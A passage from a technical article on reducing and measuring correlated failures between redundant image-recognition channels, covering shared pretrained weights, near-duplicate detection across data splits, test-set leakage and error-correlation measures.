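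| Yellow circles indicate tennis balls, in unaltered ImageNet | CIFAR-10, which has no class for tennis balls | Yes, with both methods |

The bias in the last row arose without any tampering with the pretraining data. Networks that Salman and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not react to the yellow circles in this way, so the bias must have come from ImageNet. Each experiment tested single networks, not redundant pairs, but two channels that inherit the same bias have a common cause of failure.

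### Do networks with shared weights fail together?

Choi and colleagues measured the dependence more directly, on five tasks in which networks outline organs, polyps or tumours in medical images. They froze publicly available pretrained networks and trained small output layers on top, with four random seeds for each. For every test image, they scored how well the predicted outline overlapped the correct one, then correlated these scores between each pair of networks. The ranges below cover the five tasks, for a pool of 17 pretrained networks.

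| What the pair has in common | Mean correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained weights | 0.959 to 0.989 |
| The same family of networks, but different weights | 0.400 to 0.745 |
| Neither | 0.194 to 0.650 |

These figures compare scores rather than failures, so they are not values of ρ. In the main pool of 11 networks, however, a clear gap between pairs with shared and separate weights remained when Choi and colleagues counted the lowest third of the scores as failures. All the output layers for a task learned from the same images, and a frozen network limits how much they can differ, so two channels with separate partitions would probably correlate less. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap. This may be partly because networks with different weights became more alike, since their correlation sometimes rose.

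Accuracy indirectly measures the same dependence, since averaging several networks' outputs helps more when their errors differ. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, 2023) fine-tuned groups of five networks, either from one set of pretrained weights or from five. The groups with five sets were more accurate by 0.17 to 2.42 percentage points. Networks that started from the same weights stayed so close together that averaging the weights of two of them did not significantly reduce accuracy. More aggressive training could push them further apart, but they then lost the benefit of pretraining.

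Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) report a contrasting result in *Picking on the Same Person*. They trained pairs of networks on photographs of celebrities, one to detect earrings and the other necklaces, and compared how often both failed on the same picture with how often this would happen by chance. The excess over chance was largest for networks trained from scratch, smaller for networks built on frozen pretrained features, and smallest for pretrained networks that were fully fine-tuned. They suggest that the networks trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while pretraining on a much broader collection protected the others. The two networks in each pair performed different tasks, so the result may not hold for redundant channels, but it is still a reason not to assume that training from scratch makes channels independent.

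Evidence from language models is only suggestive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same company or share an architecture. More accurate models also agree more, so some of the similarity may not come from shared parts. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that the average error rates of networks on different tasks rise and fall together as their underlying pretrained model changes, but these averages do not show whether two networks fail on the same input.

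### Choosing the weights

The most direct remedy is to start each channel from different pretrained weights. Files with different names can share an origin, so the developer should check where the weights came from. DINOv2-B and DINOv2-S, two of the networks that Choi and colleagues tested, differ in size but learned from the same larger network. Weights from separate training runs can also share all their pretraining data. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) describes starting each network from weights pretrained on a different subset of a large dataset, which avoids some of this overlap.

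Using different pretrained weights reduces the dependence between networks' failures but does not remove it. Choi and colleagues rated groups of four networks, each with its own pretrained weights, on a scale where four networks with uncorrelated failures would score 4. The average ratings for the five tasks ranged from 1.56 to 2.92.

If the channels must share pretrained weights, Salman and colleagues' results support using full fine-tuning rather than frozen features, and choosing fine-tuning data that counteracts any known bias. This helps only with biases the developer has already found.

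A developer can combine several of the following units, for example by splitting the images by place and giving each channel its own pretrained weights.

| Unit kept apart | What the channels no longer share | What they can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The same image file | Neighbouring frames of the same scene |
| Sequence | Consecutive frames and labelling errors that run through a clip | Other clips from the same drive |
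| Drive | The weather, light and camera condition of one trip | Streets, vehicles and near-duplicates from other drives |
| Place | Buildings, road layout and posters | Vehicles, camera types, and drives that cross a border |
| Vehicle | A badly mounted or faulty camera on one car | Streets, camera types and labelling rules |
| Patient | One person's anatomy and diagnosis | Scanners and the hospital's procedures |
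| Hospital | Local scanners, staff and procedures | Scanner models and common diagnostic guidelines |
| Pretrained weights | Blind spots that arose in one pretraining run | Pretraining data, and the fine-tuning data unless the developer splits it too |

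## Finding near-duplicates that cross the split

Group labels miss some near-duplicates, such as the recordings of two cars in a convoy, and pictures collected from the web often have no group labels. A developer has to compare the images themselves to find the remaining near-duplicates.

The search has to compare A's partition with B's, and both partitions with the common test set. With 50,000 images in each partition, comparing A's with B's alone involves 2.5 billion pairs. That is too many for people to check, so developers use a program to pick out likely near-duplicates and have people judge only those.

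### Exact and perceptual hashes

The fastest check is an exact hash, a short code computed from a file. Identical files have identical codes, so a program can find them by sorting the codes, without comparing every pair. But changing a single byte changes the code, so a copy of a photograph no longer matches the original if someone saves it again as a JPEG or edits the date stored in the file. Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file still finds copies with an edited date, but not copies saved again as JPEGs.

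Levine and Feizi's hash has the same limit, since a slightly brighter copy may end up in a different partition from the original.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image. One common version shrinks the image to 9 by 8 grey pixels and records, for each pixel that has a neighbour on its right, which of the two is brighter. This gives 64 bits. Recompressing or slightly brightening the image changes few of them, so a search for near-duplicates reports any two images whose hashes differ in only a few bits. A mirror image or a tight crop changes many bits, and the search misses it. The search also produces false matches, for example between photos of two different empty motorways under a bright sky, which have much the same pattern of light and dark.

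### Pixel distance and structural similarity

Pixel distance compares two images of the same size by subtracting them pixel by pixel, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The distance is zero for identical images, but it can be large for images that a person would call the same. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.1 produces a distance of 5.5. Shifting a picture of a zebra crossing sideways by the width of a stripe can produce a far larger distance.

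The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images. It is less sensitive to uniform brightening, but shifts and stretches still lower the score.

Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, show why neither pixel distance nor SSIM is enough on its own to identify near-duplicates. They needed to remove every image that resembled one of their test images from a large training set. For one picture of a bird, an almost identical copy was at a pixel distance of 7.76, while a different picture was closer, at 7.69. Any threshold that catches the copy also catches the other picture. They found similar problems with SSIM, so they used the two measures only to list the 100 closest candidates for each test image, then checked those candidates by eye.

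The creators of CIFAR-10 had also searched for near-duplicates by pixel distance, and hundreds still remained between its training and test sets.

### Nearest neighbours in a network's feature space

A trained image network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, before it assigns a class. Images with similar content tend to have similar features even when their pixels differ. The program can therefore list each image's nearest neighbours by comparing features instead of pixels.

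Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on the dataset they wanted to search. During training they showed it altered versions of each image, which encouraged it to give an image and its altered copies similar features. They then scaled every feature vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors at an angle φ is 2 − 2 cos φ, so ranking pairs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by angle, the usual measure in image search.

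The choice of network affects which duplicates the search finds. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) first tried CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, but the results were unsatisfactory, so they switched to DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. With any network, the search can miss copies that differ in a way the network is sensitive to, and it will propose false pairs when the network is insensitive to a difference. For example, two white vans of the same model on different streets may come out as close neighbours.

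A search can also miss duplicates if it lists too few neighbours for each image. Kisel and colleagues listed five. In driving video, the five nearest neighbours of a frame are probably the frames just before and after it, which a split by sequence has already put in the same partition. A copy in the other partition would rank sixth or lower and be left off the list. The developer should therefore search for neighbours of each of A's images among B's images only.

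### Choosing a threshold and reviewing the pairs

A strict threshold misses altered copies, while a loose one produces more false pairs for reviewers to reject. Kisel and colleagues chose a threshold they judged loose enough to catch every true duplicate, then sorted the candidates by hand.

Barz and Denzler had one annotator go through the pairs in order of increasing distance instead of using a fixed threshold. The annotator looked at both images and a picture of their pixel differences, and stopped after judging 20 pairs in a row to be different. This rule saves work but can end the search too early. If 5% of the next pairs are still duplicates, the chance that 20 in a row contain none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

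A developer can check the cut-off by reviewing a random sample of the pairs beyond it. If a sample of 300 pairs contains no duplicates, the developer can be 95% confident that duplicates make up less than 1% of the pairs beyond the cut-off. If there are 40,000 such pairs, up to 400 of them could still be duplicates.

Reviewers also need a written definition of what to reject. Kisel and colleagues distinguish altered versions of one photograph, such as crops, mirror images and copies with added text, from photographs of the same object taken at different times or from slightly different angles. In ImageNet's "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A reviewer who looks only for altered copies would accept most of those 34 images.

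### Assigning whole clusters

Once reviewers have confirmed the pairs, the program links the images in each pair and treats all images connected by a chain of links as one cluster. The developer then assigns each whole cluster to A or B. If the definition of a near-duplicate is loose, the chains can grow very long, as with drives that share places, so the developer may have to accept only close matches as links. The developer can search the finished partitions again to check whether any pairs still cross the split.

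If a cluster contains a test image, the developer can delete the training copies or replace the test image. Deleting the copies is simpler. But if they are among the few training images of a rare condition, such as a flooded road, it is better to keep them and find a new test image.

### The CIFAR duplicates

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the first in ten classes and the second in 100. Both come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million web pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For every test image, Barz and Denzler found the nearest training image in feature space, and the annotator put the pair into one of four categories:

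- **Exact duplicate:** almost all pixels are approximately identical.
- **Near-duplicate:** both images come from the same camera shot, but with different processing, such as a colour shift or a change of scale.
- **Very similar:** the contents differ, but a person notices only at second glance.
- **Different:** everything else.

They counted the first three as duplicates and also searched for pairs within the test set.

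| Dataset | Test images with a duplicate in the training set | Duplicates within the test set | Total as a share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 286 | 39 | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 891 | 104 | 10% |

In their abstract, Barz and Denzler report that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training sets, but these totals include duplicates within the test sets. Without those, the shares are 2.9% and 8.9%. Most of the pairs were near-duplicates, and CIFAR-10 contained no exact duplicates.

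Networks had much lower error rates on test images that had a duplicate in the training set. ResNet-110, a standard image network, misclassified none of these images in CIFAR-10, compared with 5.3% of the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 2.9% of them, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set.

Barz and Denzler then built ciFAIR, a version of both datasets that keeps the original training images but replaces every duplicate in the test sets with a new picture from Tiny Images. They compared each candidate replacement with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data to make sure it was not another duplicate. They trained six networks on the training sets and tested them on the old and new test sets. Three of the six are shown here.

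| Network | CIFAR-10 error, old test set | CIFAR-10 error, ciFAIR | CIFAR-100 error, old test set | CIFAR-100 error, ciFAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| PyramidNet-272-200 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

The results show that the 9% to 14% relative drop in accuracy described in the abstract is actually a relative increase in the error rate, which ranges from 7.7% to 13.7% over all six networks. PyramidNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 82.95% to 80.62%, a relative loss of only 2.8%. The change in the error rate is more useful for a safety case, which has to bound the probability of failure.

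Removing the duplicates made only two networks swap places in the ranking on CIFAR-10, and none on CIFAR-100. It therefore matters more for estimating how often a network fails than for deciding which network is best.

### Why another count found more than twice as many

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) searched the same CIFAR-10 test set and found that about 800 of its images, or 8%, were near-duplicates of training images. They counted a pair if both images showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, colour, stretch or position differed, but not if the object had turned.

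Barz and Denzler required near-duplicates to come from the same camera shot, and they counted other pairs only if a person would need a second glance to notice the difference. Two photographs of the same parked aircraft taken a minute apart would meet Recht and colleagues' definition but might not meet Barz and Denzler's narrower one. The two groups also searched for duplicates differently.

| Search | Candidates for each test image | What counts as a duplicate |
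|---|---|---|
| Barz and Denzler | The nearest training image in feature space | The same shot, or a difference visible only at second glance |
| Recht and colleagues | The ten nearest by pixel distance and the ten nearest by SSIM | The same object in the same pose |
| Yilmaz and Heckel | The 100 nearest by pixel distance and the 100 nearest by SSIM | A shared main object, secondary object or specific background |

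Checking up to 20 candidates instead of one could also have raised the count, and neither study separates this effect from the effect of the definition. A result such as "we found duplicates for 3% of the test images" therefore means little without the search method and the definition of a duplicate.

For redundant channels, the definition of a near-duplicate should depend on which faults the split is meant to keep to one channel. Finding copies of the same shot may be enough to keep a single wrong label from reaching both channels. If both channels could learn to ignore the same poster at a bus stop, the search also has to find images that share a background, as Yilmaz and Heckel's did.

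Recht and colleagues also show why reshuffling does not expose the problem. They combined the original training and test images, drew new random test sets and retrained three networks on the rest. Accuracy stayed close to the original. VGG, an older image network, scored 93.5% to 94.0%, compared with 93.0% before. Every random split again puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so a stable score over several splits is not evidence that there are none.

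When Recht and colleagues tested VGG and ResNet networks on a newly collected test set, accuracy fell from about 93% to about 85%. The networks were right on 99% to 100% of the near-duplicates in the old test set, but these made up only 8% of it, so they explain at most one percentage point of the fall. A test set without near-duplicates can still be too easy because it resembles the training data in other ways.

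### ImageNet and larger training sets

ImageNet's creators removed duplicates only within each class. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images have pixel-identical copies in the training set, each under a different label. Many show two similar dog breeds or several objects, so more than one label is defensible. Kisel and colleagues confirmed the count and found another 269 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set.

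Larger training sets overlap with more test images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues pretrained networks on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images. They used network features to search both JFT-300M and ImageNet's training set for images shared with common test sets.

| Images tested | Training data searched | Images with a duplicate | Share | Source |
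|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | ImageNet, exact copies only | 797 | 1.6% | Vasudevan and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation | ImageNet, near-duplicates only | 269 | 0.5% | Kisel and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation | ImageNet | 890 | 1.8% | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation | JFT-300M | 5,536 | 11% | Sun and colleagues |
| COCO validation subset (object detection) | JFT-300M | 1,648 | about 21% | Sun and colleagues |
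| PASCAL VOC 2007 test (object detection) | JFT-300M | 201 | 4% | Sun and colleagues |

If the 890 images include the 797 exact copies, Sun and colleagues found fewer than 100 other near-duplicates, compared with the 269 that Kisel and colleagues found. As with CIFAR-10, the count depends on who searched and what method they used.

When Sun and colleagues removed the duplicates from the ImageNet and COCO validation images, the networks' scores changed by no more than 0.3 points. One plausible reason is that the networks had learned JFT's labels for the duplicates rather than the answers the tests required. Still, a team whose channels start from pretrained weights should compare its test set with the pretraining data too, if it has access to that data.

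### From test-set counts to training partitions

These counts mostly cover copies between training and test data. Barz and Denzler deliberately left out duplicates within the training set because these are not critical for comparing networks. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a developer of redundant channels splits the training set in two, and duplicates within it can then reach both channels.

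The rate of duplicates between the test and training sets gives a rough estimate of the rate between partitions if the test images were drawn at random from the same collection. A training image is then about as likely as a test image to have a duplicate among the other training images. If duplicates come in pairs, a random split separates half of the pairs. For CIFAR-100, 8.9% of test images had a duplicate in the training set, so about 4.5% of each partition would have one in the other partition. For CIFAR-10, the estimate is 1.4% from Barz and Denzler's count and 4% from Recht and colleagues'.

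For ImageNet, such an estimate would be far too high. Exact copies of 1.6% of the validation images appear in the training set, which suggests that 0.8% of each training partition would have an exact copy in the other. Kisel and colleagues searched the training set directly and found 5,836 images in groups of two to four identical copies. These make up about 0.5% of the training set, so only about 0.2% of each partition would have a copy in the other. The validation images were not a random draw, because they came from a later round of collection, up to three years after the training images. A developer should therefore search for copies between the actual partitions instead of inferring the overlap from a published test-set count.

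### When both channels learn from the same content

Near-duplicates across the partitions matter because a network can learn nearly as much from a copy as from the original. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this by training 1,000 networks on random parts of a sample of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They defined one image's influence on another as how much better the networks that had trained on the first predicted the second, compared with those that had not. In one example, an image had an influence of 0.6680 on its own prediction, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on the same prediction. If A trains on one of these images and B on the other, the split does almost nothing to make their training differ for that picture.

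The same measurement can find duplicates without comparing pixels. For an ordinary image, training on the image itself usually has by far the largest influence. Meeus and colleagues looked for images where a second training image had almost as much influence, and the six clearest cases all had an obvious near-duplicate. The drawback is that this method requires training so many networks.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) had used a similar method to trace how single training images affected predictions on test images. They trained 2,000 ImageNet networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For 2.92% of the test images, they found a training image, usually only one, that raised the probability of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. When the effect exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together.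 They also tried training only the last layer of each network, using features from a single full network. This took much less computation but failed to detect the memorised images.

A split can make channels differ by giving only one of them a single image of this sort, but a near-duplicate in the other partition removes that difference. As with the mobility scooter clip, both channels then benefit if the labels are right and learn the same mistake if they are wrong.

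Exact copies in ImageNet are less likely to cause shared mistakes than frames from one driving clip, because most groups of these copies contain conflicting labels. If channel A learns that a picture shows one breed of dog and channel B learns that it shows another, the two are more likely to disagree. Frames from one clip often share a labelling error, so both channels can learn the same mistake.

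### When the test set leaks into the partitions

Near-duplicates between a partition and the test set distort the measurement of how often the channels fail, separately and together.

Suppose each channel is wrong on 10% of new images and both are wrong on 6%, so that ρ is 0.56. Suppose also that 10% of the test images have a near-duplicate in the training data, that these images would otherwise be as hard as the rest, and that a channel is always right on an image if it trained on the near-duplicate. The CIFAR results above come close to this last assumption. The effect on ρ depends on whether one channel or both trained on the near-duplicates.

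| Training copies of the leaked test images | Measured failures of each channel | Measured coincident failures | Measured ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 0.56 |
| One copy each, half of them in A's partition and half in B's | 9.5% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| Copies in both partitions | 9% | 5.4% | 0.56 |

When only one channel has trained on a copy of a test image, it has memorised the answer, so the two can't fail together on that image, but the other channel still fails as often as before. Coincident failures therefore drop by 10% while each channel's own failures drop by only 5%, which makes the pair look more independent than it is. When both channels have trained on a copy, ρ stays almost the same but the team underestimates every failure rate, so an unchanged ρ doesn't prove that the test set is clean. A leak through shared pretraining data can have the same effect if the pretraining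 taught the network the answer.

The error can be much worse for rare conditions. If all the test images of mobility scooters come from a clip that also supplied frames to A's partition, the team may record no coincident failures on scooters, even if both channels would miss the next scooter.

Leakage can also make a network look worse than it is. Vasudevan and colleagues removed the exact copies of validation images from ImageNet's training set. They then retrained ResNet-50, which was trained from scratch, and ViT-3B, a much larger network pretrained on three billion images.

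| Network | Training data | Accuracy on all validation images | Accuracy on the 797 leaked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With the copies | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Without the copies | 76.0% | 40.2% |
| ViT-3B | With the copies | 89.5% | 42.5% |
| ViT-3B | Without the copies | 89.4% | 45.1% |

The networks had learned the copies' training labels, which are scored as wrong on the validation set. Two channels that had both trained on the copies would have shown more coincident failures, but many of these would have been acceptable answers marked wrong. Reviewers had already listed every acceptable label for 331 of the copies, and the training label was on the list for 219 of them.

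Even without the copies, accuracy on the 797 images stayed far below average, so the images themselves are difficult or ambiguous. Kisel and colleagues report a similar result from leaving the exact duplicates out of the validation set. Accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage point for EfficientNetV2, which had trained on ImageNet, and by 0.7 points for OpenCLIP, which they tested without any ImageNet training. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from removing ambiguous images rather than leaked answers.

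### Does removing duplicates lower the error correlation?

None of these studies removed duplicates between two training partitions and measured ρ before and after. Vasudevan and colleagues came closest, but they removed copies of test images and measured the accuracy of single networks.

In the missing experiment, a team would divide one dataset twice, once by shuffling single images and once by keeping every cluster of near-duplicates whole, with partitions of the same size and mix of conditions. It would train several pairs of channels on each version, with different seeds, and measure ρ on a common test set that contains no duplicates of any training image.

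In Gottschalk and colleagues' test on handwritten letters, training on separate halves of the data reduced ρ by 0.13, so duplicates could raise it again by about that much at most. If this increase were proportional to the share of images with a copy on the other side of the split, which is only a guess, the 4.5% overlap estimated for CIFAR-100 would raise ρ by about 0.006, a change few teams could detect. In driving video shuffled by frame, almost every image has a near-duplicate on the other side, so most of the benefit of the split could disappear.

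## Measuring the dependence that remains between the trained channels

To find out how often the two channels will fail together, a developer has to run both on the common test set and count their failures, even if the training data were split cleanly.

Suppose a team tests two detectors on 10,000 images that each show a pedestrian. A detector is right if it reports the pedestrian and wrong if it does not.

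| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,580 | 120 |
| A wrong | 120 | 180 |

Each channel fails on 300 of the 10,000 images, or 3%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 9 images, but they both fail on 180. The usual measures of dependence can all be calculated from the number of images on which both channels fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, and neither fails. A team that publishes these four counts therefore lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

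| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coincident failure rate | 180 / 10,000 | 1.8% |
| Error correlation, ρ | (0.018 − 0.03²) / (0.03 × 0.97) | 0.59 |
| Share of A's failures that B repeats | 180 / 300 | 60% |
| Disagreement rate | (120 + 120) / 10,000 | 2.4% |
| Ratio to independence | 0.018 / 0.03² | 20 |
| Share of the ideal gain realised | (0.03 − 0.018) / (0.03 − 0.03²) | 41% |

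If either channel can trigger the brakes, the coincident failure rate is the rate at which the car misses pedestrians, so a safety argument needs this number first. The other measures help explain it or compare it with an ideal.

Measuring false alarms requires a second table, made from images without pedestrians. On these images, the car brakes wrongly if either channel raises a false alarm, so it does so less often when the channels' errors overlap. If each channel raised a false alarm on 3% of these images, the car would brake wrongly on 5.9% of them with independent errors, but on 4.2% with the overlap shown above.

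These figures are estimates. If the images were independent, the 95% interval for the 180 coincident failures would be roughly 154 to 206. Frames from one drive are not independent, so the team should calculate the interval by resampling whole drives, just as Choi and colleagues kept each patient's slices together. Showing that ρ is very low is much harder, because it takes about as much test data as testing the whole system directly.

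### Why ρ alone misleads

Suppose A fails on 1% of images and B on 10%, and B fails on every image that A does. B never catches a pedestrian that A misses, so the pair is no better than A alone. Yet ρ is only 0.30, because B also fails on many images that A gets right. ρ can reach 1 only if both channels fail equally often, which they may not do when one partition is larger or cleaner than the other.

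ρ also depends on which images the team tests. Take 1,000 difficult night images, on which each channel fails 500 times and both fail 250 times. That is exactly what independence predicts, so ρ is 0. Now add 9,000 daytime images that both channels get right. Each channel's failure rate drops to 5% and the coincident failure rate to 2.5%, but ρ rises to 0.47. The channels and their failures are the same as before. A team that tests only on hard scenes could therefore report a much lower ρ than a team that tests the same channels on ordinary driving.

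Wrong labels in the test set raise the measured ρ. Suppose each channel is wrong on 1% of images, independently of the other, and 1% of the test labels are also wrong. When both channels classify a mislabelled image correctly, the test counts a coincident failure. The measured ρ is then about 0.49, although the true value is 0. The team should check the label of every coincident failure before drawing conclusions. It should also check a random sample of the images that both channels apparently got right, since both may have repeated the labeller's mistake.

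### Comparing the count with independence

Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of coincident failures by the rate that independence predicts. They are concerned with people whom several automated systems all reject, such as a job applicant whom every company's software screens out. They use a ratio because inaccurate systems will often fail together even if their failures are independent. On three fairness datasets, sharing training data generally raised the ratio. This supports the idea that separate data reduces dependence, at least when dependence is measured relative to accuracy.

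However, the ratio depends on the channels' accuracy as well as on the dependence between their failures. For two channels that each fail with probability p, it equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p and cannot exceed 1/p. If each channel fails on 20% of inputs, the ratio is at most 5, even when the channels are identical. If each fails on one input in 10,000, a ρ of only 0.01 gives a ratio of about 101. A higher ratio therefore does not always mean that the second channel repeats more of the first one's failures.

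Another approach is to ask how much of the possible benefit the redundancy delivers. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, divide the gain from combining several programs by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For two equally accurate channels, where one correct output is enough, the failures removed are p − P(both fail). Independence would remove p − p². Substituting the formula for P(both fail) gives

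Share of the ideal gain = 1 − ρ

This share can be high even when the channels are far from independent. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000, with ρ = 0.01, realise 99% of the ideal gain, because they remove almost as many failures as independent channels would. But they fail together about 100 times as often as independent channels. A safety case that relies on a failure rate of one in 100 million needs to report this ratio.

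### What separate halves did to small networks

Gottschalk and colleagues directly tested what splitting the training data changes. They trained pairs of small image networks on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, the source of the handwritten letters mentioned earlier. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training data, architecture and method of choosing starting weights, and repeated every combination ten times.

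The table compares pairs of networks trained on the same data with pairs trained on separate halves. In all four rows, the two networks also differ in architecture and starting method. The last two columns come from the formula p² + ρp(1 − p), not from the study, and assume that both networks have the average accuracy.

| Dataset | Training data | ρ | Average accuracy | Coincident failures (calculated) | Expected under independence (calculated) |
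|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Same | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| EMNIST | Separate halves | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 0.74 | 72.1% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate halves | 0.65 | 66.3% | 25.9% | 11.4% |

Training on separate data lowered ρ on both datasets but did not reduce coincident failures on either. They stayed at about 6.5% on EMNIST and increased by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10. The networks also became less accurate, which cancelled the benefit of lower correlation on EMNIST and outweighed it on CIFAR-10.

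The relative measures still improved. On EMNIST, the ratio to independence fell from 8.3 to 6.0 and the share of the ideal gain rose from 29% to 42%. On CIFAR-10, the ratio fell from 2.9 to 2.3 and the share rose from 26% to 35%. A team that reported only these figures could present the split as a success, even though the system would fail at least as often as without it.

Changing the architecture or initialization method barely affected ρ on either dataset, but these design changes were small. One architecture had two convolutional layers and the other added a third. The initialization methods were two versions of the same scheme, which draw random weights from differently shaped distributions. The result is therefore weak evidence about channels whose designs differ more.

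### The unexplained gap in accuracy

The fall in accuracy is puzzling. Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on only half of the data so that pairs with shared data would not have an unfair advantage. If so, networks in the two arrangements had the same number of examples and should have been about equally accurate. But the networks with separate halves were 1.5 percentage points less accurate on EMNIST and 5.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs, and Gottschalk and colleagues do not explain them.

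The networks with shared data may actually have trained on all of it. The comparison would then match a developer's real choice between giving both channels the whole dataset and giving each one half, and the split would have brought no benefit. Alternatively, something else about the separate halves may have hurt accuracy. If the networks trained on separate halves had kept their lower ρ but matched the accuracy of those that shared data, the rate of coincident failures would have been about 5.5% on EMNIST and 20.8% on CIFAR-10. The split would then have prevented 16% and 8% of coincident failures, respectively.

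A developer can avoid this ambiguity by training pairs in three arrangements:

| Arrangement | A trains on | B trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | Everything | Everything |
| Shared half | First half | First half |
| Separate halves | First half | Second half |

Comparing the shared half with the separate halves isolates the effect of the split. Comparing the full data with the separate halves shows whether the benefit of the split outweighs the harm of training each channel on less data. The team should train several pairs in each arrangement, because one pair may be unusual, and then test the pair it intends to deploy.

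### Failures when both networks are confident

Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether difficulty could explain the correlation. They used entropy as a stand-in for difficulty. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible classes, so a network that gives one letter 99% has low entropy. They added the two networks' entropies for each test image and sorted the images by their total into eight groups of equal size. If difficulty explained all the dependence, the two networks' failures should have been roughly independent within each group.

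The networks' failures were still dependent when the networks had separate data, architectures and starting methods. On EMNIST, ρ was 0.98 or higher in the four most confident groups. It fell to 0.27 in the least confident group, where statistical tests still rejected independence. On CIFAR-10, ρ fell from 0.99 in the most confident group to 0.23 in the least.

So when the networks were confidently wrong, they were almost always wrong together. Mislabelled or ambiguous test images would produce this pattern, as would misleading features that both networks had learned, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. If the errors are real, they are a problem for any system that hands control to a person only when its networks are unsure, because neither network would give a warning.

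### How much accuracy a lower correlation is worth

When failures are rare, the coincident failure rate is close to ρp, where p is each channel's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Splitting the training data reduces coincident failures only if it lowers ρ by a larger factor than it raises p. If ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.5, p can rise by up to 20% before the channels fail together more often than they did without the split. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1.3 in 10,000 would therefore outweigh the benefit, although an accuracy test might barely detect it.

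Tumer and Ghosh (1996), in *Error Correlation and Error Reduction in Ensemble Classifiers*, analysed the same trade for systems that average their networks' outputs. They divided a classifier's error rate into a part that no classifier could avoid, because the classes overlap, and an added part that comes from imperfect training. If each of N networks has the same added error E, averaging their outputs leaves

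E × (1 + δ(N − 1)) / N

Here δ is the average correlation between the errors in the networks' output values. It differs from ρ, which is based only on whether each final answer was right or wrong. With three networks, averaging their outputs leaves a third of the added error if δ is 0 and all of it if δ is 1.

Suppose three networks trained on the same data have a δ of 0.9, and training them on separate parts of the data reduces it to 0.6. Averaging their outputs then leaves 73% of a single network's added error instead of 93%. But each network also has fewer examples to learn from, and if that raises its added error by more than about 27%, the combined output becomes less accurate than it was with shared data.

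The same trade-off appears when developers train networks specifically to fail on different inputs. When one network misclassified a training image, Gottschalk and colleagues penalized the other for assigning probability to the same wrong class. With two networks on EMNIST, a moderate penalty reduced ρ to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the combined output by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%, though the individual networks became slightly less accurate. A very strong penalty pushed ρ below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from more than 91% to about 72%.

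With five networks, the best strength of the penalty depended on the voting rule.

| Weight of the penalty | Mean ρ | At least one of five right | At least three of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 93% | 64% |

A moderate penalty slightly helped a system that needs only one correct network, but it hurt a majority vote. At the highest penalty weight, the accuracy of the individual networks ranged from 39% to 91%, so most of them were poor backups. Gottschalk and colleagues also penalised the correlation itself, which produced negative values of ρ but improved the combined output even less.

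These networks learned from the same images, so the penalty was not combined with a split of the data. The penalty also requires the developer to train the channels together, so a fault in the training process could affect both.

### Estimating dependence from disagreement

Counting failures requires a labelled test set, but a developer can measure disagreement between two networks on unlabelled images. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) examines how the two are related. It builds on Nakkiran and Bansal's finding that two networks trained on separate data disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong.

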